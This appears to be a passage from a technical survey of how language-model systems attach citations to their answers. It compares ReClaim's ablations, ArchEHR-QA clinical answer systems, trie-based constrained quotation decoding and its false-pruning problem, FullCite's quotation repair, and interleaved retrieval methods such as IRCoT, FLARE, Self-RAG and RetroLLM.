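The two versions of ReClaim differ in whether the claim writer can see the passages, whether they use one model or two, and how the models are fine-tuned.

Xia and colleagues fully fine-tuned the single model, which means that training could change all of its weights (the numbers that determine a model's output). For the two-model version they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If W is one of the model's original tables of weights, the adapted model uses:

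W′ = W + BA

Training changes only B and A, which together contain far fewer numbers than W. The "two models" are therefore one Llama model with two adapters, and the program can switch adapters as it alternates between references and claims. The amount of training also differed, with the single model going through the training examples three times, the reference adapter five times and the claim adapter twice.

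The method of fine-tuning could matter because changing every weight can damage abilities a model already had. This may be why the single fine-tuned model's support scores were 9 to 10 points lower than those of the same Llama model with only a prompt, although both were given the same instruction to base each claim on its reference alone. Xia and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning fails to teach the model to follow that instruction. The training examples may contribute to the problem, since quotations make up about 60% of the text the model learns to write.

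The prompted version's references were 16–37% longer and didn't have to match the source. This made its claims easier to support, which may be a simpler explanation for some of that drop.

Another possibility is that the two-model version copies more. Its references were only 4–6% longer than the single model's, but its claims were 10–30% longer. Claims went from 68% to 83% of the length of their references on ASQA, from 67% to 72% on ELI5 and from 66% to 69% on ExpertQA. Closer copying could account for a good part of the gain on ASQA. It explains the gain less convincingly on the other two sets, where support rose by 20 points while the relative length of the claims hardly changed.

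### Replacing one model at a time

Xia and colleagues also replaced each fine-tuned model in turn with the original Llama 3 8B and a prompt. They tried two prompts for writing claims. In the first, they gave the model only the current reference and asked for a brief summary of it. In the second, they also gave it all the earlier claims and asked it to extend them using the reference.

| Reference selection | Claim writing | What the claim writer has | Support: ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA | Correctness: ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA |
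|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Prompted to summarize | New reference | 94.5 | 96.2 | 97.7 | 33.0 | 14.6 | 11.0 |
| Fine-tuned | Prompted to extend | New reference, earlier claims | 70.5 | 59.9 | 61.7 | 29.8 | 13.4 | 10.1 |
| Prompted | Fine-tuned | New reference, earlier references and claims | 89.6 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 57.7 | 18.9 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | New reference, earlier references and claims | 92.1 | 89.9 | 90.1 | 53.5 | 17.8 | 14.0 |

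The summarizing prompt had higher support scores than the full system on every question set, so a claim writer doesn't need special training to stay within its reference. But correctness on ASQA fell from 53.5 to 33.0, probably because a brief summary leaves out details. "Pelé scored 1,281 goals" would be well supported by the football reference, but it omits the other three totals, and ASQA gives credit only for listed answers that appear in the output. The answers also read badly. On ASQA they scored 29.2 on MAUVE, a measure of how closely a set of texts resembles human writing, compared with 88.1 for the full system. This is unsurprising, because the model wrote each sentence without seeing the earlier ones.

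Adding the earlier claims to the prompt and asking the model to extend them lowered support by 24 to 36 points. Neither prompt included the retrieved passages, so withholding them is not enough to guarantee well-supported claims. On ELI5 and ExpertQA, the prompt to extend earlier claims did worse than even the single fine-tuned model, which was given every passage.

The scoring may explain part of this. The entailment model checks each claim against only the newest reference, so a model that repeats an earlier claim while extending it loses credit. For the bridge question, the first pair might give the opening date from passage A. With B as the next reference, the model could write, "The bridge, which opened in March 1932, had an arch whose halves met in August 1930." Both facts come from selected references, but B supports only one, so the sentence counts as unsupported. Checking each claim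 against all the references so far would show how often this happens, but Xia and colleagues didn't report doing this. The prompt wording may also matter, since asking a model to extend a text encourages more additions than asking for a brief summary.

The fine-tuned claim writer also has earlier text in its context, and more of it, but support stayed between 84% and 90% even when a model that had not been fine-tuned selected the references. Support was 12 points higher on ASQA and 6 points higher on the other two sets than with the fully prompted version of ReClaim, which selects references in much the same way. Correctness was also higher. Fine-tuning the reference model as well added another 3 to 6 points of support.

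The fine-tuned claim writer therefore worked fairly well with references from a prompted model that had not been trained to choose them. Its answers scored slightly higher on correctness with these references than in the full system, but Xia and colleagues note that the answers were often excessively long, which gives them more chances to include the expected facts. FRONT's 7-billion-parameter model, by contrast, did worse with ChatGPT's quotations than with its own.

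### What hiding and training seem to contribute

None of these experiments changes only the text the writer can see, so we can only infer how much that restriction contributes. It probably accounts for most of the gain in support. The highest scores came from an untrained writer that was given only one reference, while fine-tuning a single model with all the passages visible left support at about 70%.

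Training the claim writer seems to let it use earlier text for continuity while staying close to the newest reference, and to preserve the details that make an answer correct. The full system scores 2 to 8 points lower on support than the summarizing prompt, but 20 points higher on correctness on ASQA and about 3 points higher on each of the other datasets.

The experiments can't rule out another possible explanation, that full fine-tuning made the single model worse at following its references. If so, an adapter trained with the passages visible might have done nearly as well as the two-model version. The replacements don't test this, because the claim writer lacked the passages in all of them.

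Xia and colleagues did not test a single model with the passages hidden. They could do this by training one adapter on both tasks and removing the question and passages whenever it writes a claim. A support score near 90% would mean that separate models are unnecessary. If the score stayed near 70%, the separate training would be the more likely cause of the gain. They could also keep two adapters but train and run the claim writer with all the passages visible.

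Attribute First (Slobodkin and colleagues) compared two ways of writing an answer while the surrounding text stayed visible to the model. The shorter variant writes the whole answer in a single response, and the other writes each sentence in a separate call. Separate calls raised the automatic support score from 72.8% to 79.5% for summaries but lowered it from 89.3% to 78.7% for answers to questions, so splitting the task into smaller calls gave no consistent benefit in this comparison.

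A rerun of ReClaim on newer models also gave mixed results. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* compared ReClaim, which used two separately trained models, with a system that uses one model and no extra training. Both systems forced quotations to match the source. With Qwen3 8B, ReClaim's claims scored 8 to 16 points higher than the other system's on similarity in meaning to their quotations, depending on the question set. With Gemma 3 12B, the difference was at most about 2 points. Similarity is a poor measure of support, though, because a claim can be very similar to its quotation and still get the date wrong.

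### Rewriting from cited sentences in hospital records

More recent evidence comes from ArchEHR-QA, a competition in which systems answer patients' questions about their time in hospital. Each system receives a question and an excerpt from the patient's notes, divided into numbered sentences, and must answer in at most 75 words.

In *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Irankhah and Fodeh (2026) describe a two-stage method for writing these answers. One model first drafts an answer that stays close to the wording of the notes and cites the sentences it uses. A second model then rewrites the draft using only the cited sentences, without adding new facts, and removes the citation marks. The first model can write a claim before its citation, but the final wording is written after the cited sentences have been chosen.

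The closest comparison used a combination of o3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1, with ten examples in the prompt.

| Method | Overall | BLEU | ROUGE | SARI | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the two-stage method | 28.28 | 2.40 | 18.59 | 56.49 | 35.64 |
| With the two-stage method | 33.53 | 9.81 | 25.16 | 59.18 | 39.98 |

The overall score is the average of the other four, which mostly measure how closely an answer resembles one written by a clinician. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases, SARI measures rewriting, and BERTScore compares meaning. None of them measures whether the notes support the answer. BLEU rose the most, but the instruction to stay close to the notes could have caused that even without the second stage.

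The comparison is also weak because it covers only 20 cases and the baseline may have used the two-stage method. Irankhah and Fodeh write that they kept the method fixed in their answer-writing experiments, yet their results list some versions with it and others apparently without. Their best score, 34.01, came from the same three models in a version whose label doesn't include the method. If that version didn't use it, the rewriting didn't improve a good system's score.

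The restriction may also have been only an instruction, since Irankhah and Fodeh don't say whether they removed the rest of the notes from the second prompt. If the notes were still there, the model could ignore the instruction and use them, whereas ReClaim's claim writer never receives the other passages. The rewriting model also works from the draft, so an unsupported detail in the draft could remain in the rewrite.

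Two other teams in the 2026 competition limited their final writer in similar ways. Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2026), in *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, had GPT-4.1 select the essential sentences and then write five candidate answers from them. A further prompt combined the points the candidates shared. This system came fourth for answer writing, while Yale's came thirteenth. Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, came ninth with a system that drafts answers, uses them to choose the essential sentences, and writes its final answer mainly from those sentences. These rankings show that restricting the writer doesn't ensure a good answer, but neither team tested its system without the restriction.

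The two systems also allow a rough comparison between writing a claim before looking for its evidence and finding the evidence first. Arvan and colleagues drafted an answer first, arguing that a model can more easily identify the sentences it relied on than judge in advance which ones will be relevant. Their selections scored 62.9 against the sentences that experts had marked as essential. Majeedi and colleagues selected sentences without drafting an answer first and scored 63.7. The teams used different models, so these scores don't settle which order is better, but drafting first had no obvious advantage.

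### Whole notes or selected sentences

The 2025 competition provides more direct comparisons between writing from the whole notes and writing from selected sentences. Its evidence score measured how well a system's citations matched the sentences experts marked. Its relevance score was the average of six measures that compare the answer with the question and those marked sentences.

In *LIMICS at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Remaki, Violle and colleagues (2025) tested a chain of prompts that drafts a free answer, finds the sentences that support it, rewrites the answer from those sentences alone and then shortens it. Compared with a single prompt, the chain raised the evidence score from 56.6 to 59.3 and relevance from 32.5 to 37.9. But the chain also used a different model for the draft and added several steps, so limiting the rewrite to the supporting sentences may not explain the improvement.

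*SzegedAI at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Nagy, Nyerges and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison that seems at first to count strongly against restricted context. Writing from selected sentences raised relevance from 0.344 to 0.382 and barely changed the evidence score, but AlignScore, the relevance measure closest to a test of support, apparently fell from 0.631 to 0.195.

That fall is probably not reliable. The six measures for the system with selected sentences average 0.272, not the 0.382 given as its overall relevance, so at least one number must be wrong. The figures for the system with the whole notes are consistent. If the only error is in AlignScore, the correct value would be about 0.86, and the apparent fall would be a rise.

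In the clearest test, *ArgHiTZ at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Cuadrón, Sagasti and colleagues, 2025) had one small medical model, Aloe 8B, answer either from the whole notes or from sentences it had extracted in a separate step. Extracting sentences first raised the evidence score from 0.408 to 0.452 but lowered the relevance score from 0.325 to 0.281.

In this case, the evidence score mainly measures how well the two-step system chose its evidence, rather than the quality of its claims, because the system added citations afterwards by matching each sentence of the answer to the most similar extracted sentence. When a model built for ranking search results selected the evidence instead, the citations improved and the evidence score rose to 0.605, but relevance stayed almost the same at 0.276 because the small model didn't use the better evidence to write better answers.

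## Forcing references to match the source word for word

A model that writes claims using only a reference will repeat any mistake in it. If the reference misquotes passage A as "Jack Lang opened the bridge on 19 March 1931", the claim will probably give the year as 1931 too. Constrained decoding prevents misquotation by blocking any token that would make the quotation differ from the source. The systems below apply it to quotations, and sometimes to document titles or numbers, but do not constrain the wording of the claims.

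### Following a tree of source sentences

ReClaim stores the source text in a prefix tree, or trie. Its program splits the retrieved passages into sentences, converts each sentence into tokens, and merges sentences for as long as they begin the same way. Suppose the passages contain these three sentences:

- The bridge opened in March 1932.
- The bridge carries eight lanes of traffic.
- The two halves of the arch met in August 1930.

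If every word is one token, the tree looks like this:

```
The
├── bridge
│   ├── opened → in → March → 1932.
│   └── carries → eight → lanes → of → traffic.
└── two → halves → of → the → arch → met → in → August → 1930.
```

At each step, the program selects the most likely of the tokens that the tree allows. The table below shows how it might quote a source to answer the question of when the bridge opened. The preferences in the second column are invented.

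| Written so far | Model's most likely token | Tokens the tree allows | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Sydney's | The | The |
| The | Sydney | bridge, two | bridge |
| The bridge | opened | opened, carries | opened |
| The bridge opened | on | in | in |
| The bridge opened in | 1932. | March | March |
| The bridge opened in March | 1932. | 1932. | 1932. |

The model chooses only twice, at "bridge" and at "opened". After that, the tree has a single path left, so the model's probabilities no longer matter. When the sentence ends, the model either starts another sentence from the top of the tree or begins the claim, so a reference always consists of complete source sentences.

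The program has to build a new tree for every question. Tools that force a model's output into a fixed format, such as a programming language, usually rely on a formal grammar instead. That doesn't work for quotations because, as *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) points out, a grammar fixed in advance can't require the output to reproduce the input.

### Rules that allow fragments

GopherCite uses a state machine, a program that tracks which part of the answer the model is writing and applies a different rule to each part. In the claim, the model can write anything. In the title, it has to exactly copy the title of a document in the prompt. In the quotation, it can copy any run of consecutive tokens from the documents and stop at any point.

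GopherCite would therefore allow the quotation "halves of the arch met", but ReClaim would not. Fragments are quicker to read, but cutting a sentence can change its meaning. If a source contains the sentence "It is a myth that the bridge opened in 1930", GopherCite's rule would allow the quotation "the bridge opened in 1930", while ReClaim would have to include the whole sentence.

Attribute First also allows fragments. Its fine-tuned version, built on a much smaller model with 447 million parameters, blocks sequences of words that don't occur in the documents and requires at least three words per span.

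Slobodkin and colleagues measured how much these fragments leave out by scoring the fine-tuned models' claims against the copied spans, and then against the full sentences containing those spans.

| Fine-tuned version | Summaries: spans | Summaries: full sentences | Questions: spans | Questions: full sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects spans, then groups them | 64.4 | 80.1 | 52.7 | 56.0 |
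| Selects and groups in one step | 48.9 | 83.9 | 44.9 | 69.2 |

In the worst case, the support score was 35 points lower with the fragments than with the sentences they came from, even though every fragment did appear in the source. Some of that difference may come from the entailment model, which has to interpret fragments that aren't grammatical sentences. For the prompted versions, the difference was at most about two points, so exact copying doesn't have to lower the score this much. The size of the drop depends on how well the model chooses where each fragment starts and ends.

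FullCite, the system in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, also requires the model to follow each claim with a document number and then a quotation of 20 to 512 characters from that document. If the model breaks a rule, FullCite discards the answer and tries again, up to three times. Each retry raises the temperature by 0.5, from 0.7 up to 2.2, which makes unlikely tokens much more common. If the last retry also fails, FullCite declines to answer.

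### How often models misquote without the constraint

ReClaim's prompted version generates references without a constraint forcing them to match the source word for word. Its references matched exactly 75.5% of the time on ASQA, 72.1% on ELI5 and 77.5% on ExpertQA. Both fine-tuned versions use the constraint and reached 100% on all three datasets. Fine-tuning alone might have raised the rate somewhat, but only the constraint guarantees 100%.

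GopherCite had a similar rate. After fine-tuning, its largest version quoted perfectly about 75% of the time on new questions without the constraint. Before fine-tuning, Menick and colleagues had found it hard to get exact quotations, especially long ones, by putting a few examples in the prompt, so they used the constraint to make their training data. They also penalized misquotations and wrong titles during reinforcement learning, because their constraint program was an unfinished prototype.

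Most of the newer models in *Verifiable by Construction* copied short quotations reliably without any constraint, so it has less to fix there.

Long passages are still difficult for models to copy. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to find particular passages in contracts, scientific papers, program code and random strings of characters, and reproduce them exactly. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest commercial-scale model they tested, got only 56% of the contract passages exactly right.

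The study also tested a program that blocks everything except text that continues the source. The table shows the percentage of exact matches, averaged over three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Contracts | Scientific papers | Code | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 13.7 | 62.3 | 76.9 | 54.5 |
| Only source text allowed | 0.0 | 62.5 | 89.4 | 54.5 |
| CopyGen | 23.6 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 88.4 |

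The constraint helped with code, but it made almost no difference for scientific papers, the task most like citing a source. It failed completely on contracts, where the model had to place each clause inside a structured format. According to Zhang and colleagues, a rule that only requires source text can't reliably determine where the requested passage starts and stops. A model that copies three sentences when the task calls for two still satisfies the rule.

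Their own method, CopyGen, adds a small trained component that also decides when to stop. It compares the model's score for the next source token with the score for the strongest alternative. The gap is usually large when the model is copying correctly and small when it makes a mistake, so CopyGen learns to adjust the scores when the gap is small. In one example, a model copying a laboratory procedure stopped after the first sentence. CopyGen raised the score of the next source word enough for the model to continue with the sentence about the control cells.

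Fine-tuning helped even more, raising the average across all four tasks from 51.9% to 91.3% without a constraint and to 95.2% with CopyGen. Some of the gain must come from learning the required format, because a wrong format also counts as a failure. Still, examples of good quotations seem to teach a model much that a word-for-word rule can't, including which text to quote.

### Real quotations that don't help

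An exact quotation can be irrelevant, misleading or hard to understand out of context. ReClaim's single fine-tuned model copied every reference exactly, but its support score was only about 70%. Menick and colleagues also warn that GopherCite can select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources.

Exact copying can also prevent a useful correction. In ReClaim's answer about football, a quoted sentence refers to Josef Bican as "he". A person quoting it would have added his name in brackets, but ReClaim's tree doesn't allow the model to do that.

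One way around this is to rewrite the sources in advance. In *From RAG to RICHES*, Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski (2024) describe RICHES, a system that alternates between writing freely and copying text from a large collection. They tried several kinds of source text, including short statements that make sense on their own. For example, "He has 7M followers on Twitter" becomes a statement that names Tom Cruise. But another language model wrote these statements from Wikipedia passages and may have introduced errors, which RICHES could then copy word for word, so a reader still has to check the original passage.

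### How an early word can settle the choice

The tree can also lead a model to a poor sentence because the model chooses one token at a time. Suppose the question is when the two sides of the bridge joined. The right sentence begins "The two halves", but the question mentions the bridge, so "bridge" may be more likely after "The". Once the model writes "The bridge", only the sentences about the opening and the traffic lanes remain. The model has to finish one of them, even if it would never have chosen either as a whole. *RetroLLM* (2024) calls this error false pruning.

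A misquotation from the FullCite paper shows how easily this could happen. A source sentence begins "Inclusive and culturally responsible learning environments affirm students value", but the model wrote "responsive" instead of "responsible". The same document has a heading containing the phrase "culturally responsive learning environments". A program that only blocks tokens could accept "responsive" as part of the heading, then force the model to continue with the text after the heading, a student's comment about teachers. According to the paper, FullCite would treat "responsive" as an error and restart the answer.

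The problem is that blocking tokens doesn't preserve the model's preferences among whole sentences. Let P(s) be the probability that the model would write sentence s without any constraint. If it had to choose among the sentences in the tree according to those preferences, the probability of s would be:

P(s | s is in the tree) = P(s) ÷ sum of P over all sentences in the tree

Constrained decoding instead rescales the probabilities separately at each step:

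q(token) = P(token | text so far) ÷ total probability of the allowed tokens

Suppose that after "The", the model gives "bridge" a probability of 0.30 and "two" 0.10, with the rest going to words that the tree blocks. After "The bridge", it mostly expects "joined", which isn't in the tree, and gives "opened" only 0.08 and "carries" 0.02. After "The two", it gives "halves" 0.90. If every other word in the three sentences is certain, the results are:

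| Sentence | P(s) | Model's preference among the three | Chance when tokens are blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in March 1932. | 0.024 | 20% | 60% |
| The bridge carries eight lanes of traffic. | 0.006 | 5% | 15% |
| The two halves of the arch met in August 1930. | 0.090 | 75% | 25% |

The model assigns the right sentence a much higher probability than the sentence about the opening, but constrained decoding selects the right one only a quarter of the time. ReClaim always takes the most likely allowed token, so it would choose the sentence about the opening every time, leaving the claim writer with only the wrong date.

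Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give a more extreme example. A model writes five binary digits, with all 32 strings equally likely. A rule allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so each of the 17 should have a probability of 1/17. If a program enforces the rule by blocking tokens one at a time, it allows both first digits, which are equally likely. The only allowed string that starts with 0 is 00000, so that string gets a probability of 1/2.

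The exact solution, which *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) also states, is to multiply each allowed token's probability by the probability that the model would then complete a valid text without help. In the bridge example, that second probability is 0.10 after "The bridge" and 0.90 after "The two". Multiplying gives 0.03 for "bridge" and 0.09 for "two", which restores the model's 75% preference for the right sentence.

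Calculating these weights exactly is usually impractical, because a program would have to consider every possible continuation. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate them. On average, it brought the output 4 to 5 times closer to the correct distribution than ordinary blocking did, and it took at most 25% longer. But they tested it on formal grammars and trained it separately for each one. A quotation system has a new set of source sentences for every question, so it couldn't use the method unchanged.

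### Keeping several openings alive

A simpler remedy is beam search, in which the program keeps several partial texts and compares them as they grow. With a beam of two, it would keep both "The bridge" and "The two". One word later, "The two halves" has a probability of 0.09 and "The bridge opened" has 0.024, so the right sentence ranks first. This works only if the program compares the model's original probabilities, because with the rescaled ones the sentence about the opening would still rank first.

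Jain and colleagues use beam search in RICHES to keep the model from getting stuck after a wrong opening. The program explores several options for copied text but only the most likely token for free text.

Beam search can still discard the right text if its opening looks unlikely. Researchers have studied this most in search systems that find a document by having a model write its identifier. *Planning Ahead in Generative Retrieval* (2024) notes that once such a system drops the beginning of an identifier, it can't recover the document. *Lost in Decoding?* (2026) calls this prefix pruning.

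Part of the cause is that the probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of everything that could follow it. *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* (2025) explains that many mediocre documents with the same opening can therefore outrank one good document. However, its analysis finds that the best single opening is still likely to lead to the most relevant document.

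These search systems can choose among millions of documents, whereas ReClaim chooses among the sentences of five passages. Its model also has those passages in its context and was trained to select sentences from such passages, so it should make this mistake less often. Xia and colleagues didn't report how often it happens.

### FullCite's comparison

The FullCite study compared three ways of getting quotations from Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The prompted version only instructs the model to quote exactly. The constrained version uses the rules described above. The repaired version lets the model write freely, then replaces a slightly wrong quotation with the closest text in the document the model named.

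To measure how close two texts are, the repair program divides the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words in both combined. It makes the replacement if the result is at least 0.7. The quotation that changes "responsible" to "responsive" shares 13 words with the source sentence, out of 15 in both combined. The result is 0.87, so the program repairs it.

The main score, evidence-span F1, measures how much the quotations overlap with text marked as the correct evidence. For ASQA and ExpertQA, GPT-5.4 Mini marked the evidence and the researchers reviewed it. BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, came with evidence already marked.

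| Method | Qwen: ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA | Gemma: ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullCite, prompted | 12.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 12.4 | 28.8 | 16.0 |
| FullCite, constrained | 55.1 | 17.4 | 27.2 | 30.0 | 20.8 | 27.3 |
| FullCite, repaired | 61.9 | 24.2 | 28.4 | 41.8 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| ReClaim | 58.2 | 44.0 | 33.6 | 42.2 | 10.3 | 13.1 |
| Generate-then-retrieve | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 75.1 | 16.8 | 32.7 |

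The constraint raised the score in five of six comparisons, and repairing the quotations afterwards did at least as well in all six. Letting the model make small mistakes and then correcting them seems to work better than making it start again.

In generate-then-retrieve, Gemma writes an answer without being asked for quotations, and a search program then looks for matching sentences in the documents. This method had the highest score on ASQA, where each question came with an average of only 1.6 documents, but did much worse on BioASQ. The ReClaim results may not reflect the original method, since the paper describes ReClaim as writing the claim first.

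Much of Qwen's improvement on ASQA, from 12.8 to 55.1, probably comes from including quotations more often rather than from their exact wording. The constraint forces the model to include a quotation after every claim, which the prompted version often failed to do. The average citation ratio on ASQA was 17.0% for the prompted version, 36.1% for the constrained version and 49.3% for the repaired version.

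The systems also declined to answer at very different rates.

| Version | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Constrained | 56.6% | 5.0% | 17.6% |
| Repaired | 41.7% | 3.5% | 17.9% |

The paper doesn't specify which model these figures describe. If they describe Qwen, the F1 score is an average over questions, and each refusal counts as zero, then the constrained version could have scored at most 43.4 on ASQA. It scored 55.1, so either the scores leave out refusals or Qwen refused much less often than the table suggests. If the scores leave out refusals, the constrained version may look better partly because it skipped hard questions.

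Refusing lowered answer quality on ASQA, where similarity to the reference answers fell from 26.7 with the prompted version to 12.5 with the constrained one. On BioASQ, which had few refusals, similarity rose from 42.2 to 52.3 for short factual questions, so the constraint doesn't always make answers worse.

### Whether exact copying improves support

None of these studies tests whether the constraint alone makes claims better supported. Xia and colleagues' ablations change the training data and the models that write the references and claims, but not the constraint. Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of allowing only source text, but they measured whether the model reproduced the requested passage and didn't ask it to make claims.

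FullCite comes closest to testing the effect of exact copying. GPT-5.4 rated how well each quotation supported its claim. All three versions scored highly, and the repaired version scored highest. But the versions also differed in how often they cited, restarted and declined to answer, so the ratings can't isolate the effect of exact copying.

FullCite also writes each claim before its quotation, so the constraint can affect only later claims. Another risk of this order is that repair can insert a quotation that contradicts the claim. Suppose the model writes that a bridge opened in 1930 and supports this with the made-up quotation "The bridge did open in 1930". If the source contains the sentence "The bridge did not open in 1930", the program would insert it because the two sentences share six of seven words.

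When the reference comes first, exact copying can improve the claim, because the claim is then based on real text, but the measured support score could fall. Without the constraint, a model can alter a quotation to fit the claim it is likely to make, which raises any score that compares the claim with that quotation. FullCite's results with Qwen are consistent with this, although FullCite uses a different order. The constraint lowered the similarity between claims and quotations from 56.6 to 51.6 on ASQA and by about 11 points on the other two sets. With Gemma, however, similarity rose on two of the three sets. A fair test would therefore have to check the claims from both versions against the original source text and count any quotation that doesn't appear there as no support.

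## Searching again while the answer is being written

ReClaim can pick a new reference for every claim, but only from the passages that one search returned before the writing began. If that search missed a page, changing the order of references and claims won't retrieve it. For example, a search for "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" finds a page about this roller coaster, but the page doesn't include the country. To answer, a system has to work out that a company called Mack Rides built it and then search for Mack Rides.

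Few citation systems search again while writing an answer. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, only 4% of the approaches that use external sources retrieve them during writing.

The Lost Gravity example comes from *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022), which introduced IRCoT. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to request its own searches. RetroLLM, presented at a conference in July 2025, has the model write its evidence directly from an indexed copy of Wikipedia.

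| System | When it searches | What it searches for | What it writes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCoT | After every sentence of reasoning | That sentence | The next sentence of reasoning |
| FLARE | When a draft of the next sentence contains an unlikely token | The draft without its doubtful words, or questions about them | A new version of the same sentence |
| Self-RAG | When the model writes a token that calls for a search | The question and the previous sentence | One candidate sentence per passage, with grades |
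| RetroLLM | When the model starts a new piece of evidence | Key phrases from the model | An exact quotation, then another one or the answer |

### Searching for the last sentence or the next one

IRCoT starts by using the question as a search query. The language model then writes one sentence of reasoning, using the question, the paragraphs collected so far and its earlier sentences. The program uses that sentence as the next query and adds the results to the collection. The two steps repeat until a sentence contains "answer is" or the model reaches the eight-step limit. The collection never exceeds 15 paragraphs.

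The program then discards the reasoning, gives the same model all the collected paragraphs and has it answer from scratch. Trivedi and colleagues found that this worked better than taking the answer from the original reasoning. IRCoT therefore finishes searching before the model starts writing the final answer, and the last step is ordinary retrieval-augmented generation with a better set of passages.

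FLARE bases its searches on the sentence the model is about to write, because the previous sentence is a poor query if the next one is about something else. The model drafts the next sentence without any search results. If every token in the draft has at least a certain probability, the draft goes straight into the answer. Otherwise, the program turns the draft into a query, and the model rewrites the sentence with the new documents in its context. The program drops documents from earlier searches to save space.

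An error in the draft can make the search results misleading. If the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania (he attended the University of Delaware), a search for that sentence may return pages that seem to confirm it. To avoid this, FLARE can delete the low-probability words from the query or have another model write a question about them, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

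FLARE has a weakness as a citation system. Sentences that the model is confident about may well be true, but they go into the answer without a retrieved source. Setting the probability threshold to 1 makes FLARE search for every sentence.

### Training a model to search

Self-RAG adds special tokens to the model's vocabulary. Before each sentence, the model predicts a token that indicates whether to search. If it calls for a search, a retriever returns several passages, and the model works with each of them separately. It grades the passage's relevance, writes a candidate sentence, and then grades how well the passage supports that sentence and how useful the sentence is. Each candidate gets a score:

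score = P(sentence | question, passage, earlier text) + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

The last three terms use the probability the model assigns to the best grade of each kind, such as "fully supported". Suppose that for the bridge question, the model writes "The bridge opened in August 1930" from passage B with probability 0.5 and "The bridge opened in March 1932" from passage A with probability 0.3. If the support terms are 0.2 and 0.9 and the other grades are equal, the second sentence scores 0.5 higher, even though the model was more likely to write the first.

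Self-RAG is a reference-first system that mildly restricts context, since it writes each candidate sentence from a single passage. GopherCite also gives its writer one document at a time.

To create the training data, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 grade between 4,000 and 20,000 examples of each kind. They trained a smaller model to imitate those grades, then used it to add the special tokens to 150,000 existing examples, along with retrieved passages wherever it predicted a search would help. As with FRONT and ReClaim, the training answers existed before the evidence for them was selected.

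RetroLLM has no separate search step. It stores Wikipedia in an FM-index, a compressed index that lets a program look up any phrase and the tokens that can follow it. It answers a question in five steps:

1. The model writes one to three key phrases, or clues. The index blocks any phrase that doesn't occur in Wikipedia.
2. A program ranks documents by the clues they contain, giving more weight to rare ones. It combines this ranking with one based on words that a second model suggests.
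3. The program finds the text around the clues in the top documents, and a ranking model scores each of these windows for relevance to the question.
4. The model writes a quotation, using only text from those documents. The program raises the score of any token that leads to a relevant window.
5. The model either starts another quotation or writes the answer.

The adjustment in the fourth step is:

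new token score = original token score + 100 × relevance of the best window it leads to

This reduces false pruning, in which an early word commits the model to the wrong sentence. For example, if the question is when the two sides of the bridge joined, a high score for the window about the halves of the arch would make the program favor "The two" over "The bridge".

RetroLLM writes all its evidence before the answer, which makes it a quote-first system that searches as it quotes.

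### Changing only the search

Jiang and colleagues ran the cleanest tests of when to search. They kept the model (GPT-3.5) and settings fixed, and varied only when the program searched and what it searched for. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or, for ASQA, the share of the listed answers that appeared in the output. Questions in 2WikiMultihopQA need two facts, and those in StrategyQA have yes-or-no answers.

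| Search method | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, for the question | 39.4 | 68.6 | 40.0 |
| Every 16 tokens, for the last 16 tokens | 43.2 | 71.2 | 39.9 |
| Every sentence, for the previous sentence | 39.0 | 71.0 | 39.9 |
| FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 | 41.3 |

FLARE gained nearly 12 points over a single search on the two-fact questions but only about 1 point on ASQA. On ELI5, neither a single search nor FLARE gave a significant gain over no search. Most studies of citation order use ASQA and ELI5, so they would probably miss much of the benefit of searching again.

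The choice of query mattered more than the number of searches. On 2WikiMultihopQA, searching before every sentence with the previous sentence as the query was no better than searching once. Using a draft of the next sentence instead raised the score from 39.0 to 48.8, and removing the draft's low-confidence words raised it to 51.0. Extra searches could also reduce accuracy, as happened on StrategyQA when FLARE searched for more than about half of the sentences.

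Trivedi and colleagues got much better results using the previous sentence as the query. With GPT-3, their method, IRCoT, found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs than a single search did. It also improved answers by 7 to 13 points on three of the four question sets, including 2WikiMultihopQA. One likely reason is that IRCoT keeps the earlier paragraphs and writes a new answer at the end, whereas the version in Jiang and colleagues' comparison discards old documents and keeps the sentences already written.

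The IRCoT study also comes close to measuring unsupported statements. The researchers checked GPT-3's reasoning by hand on 40 questions from each set and counted the answers that contained a false fact. Compared with a single search, IRCoT reduced that number by 50% on HotpotQA and 40% on 2WikiMultihopQA. But a true statement from memory would pass this check even if none of the retrieved paragraphs supported it.

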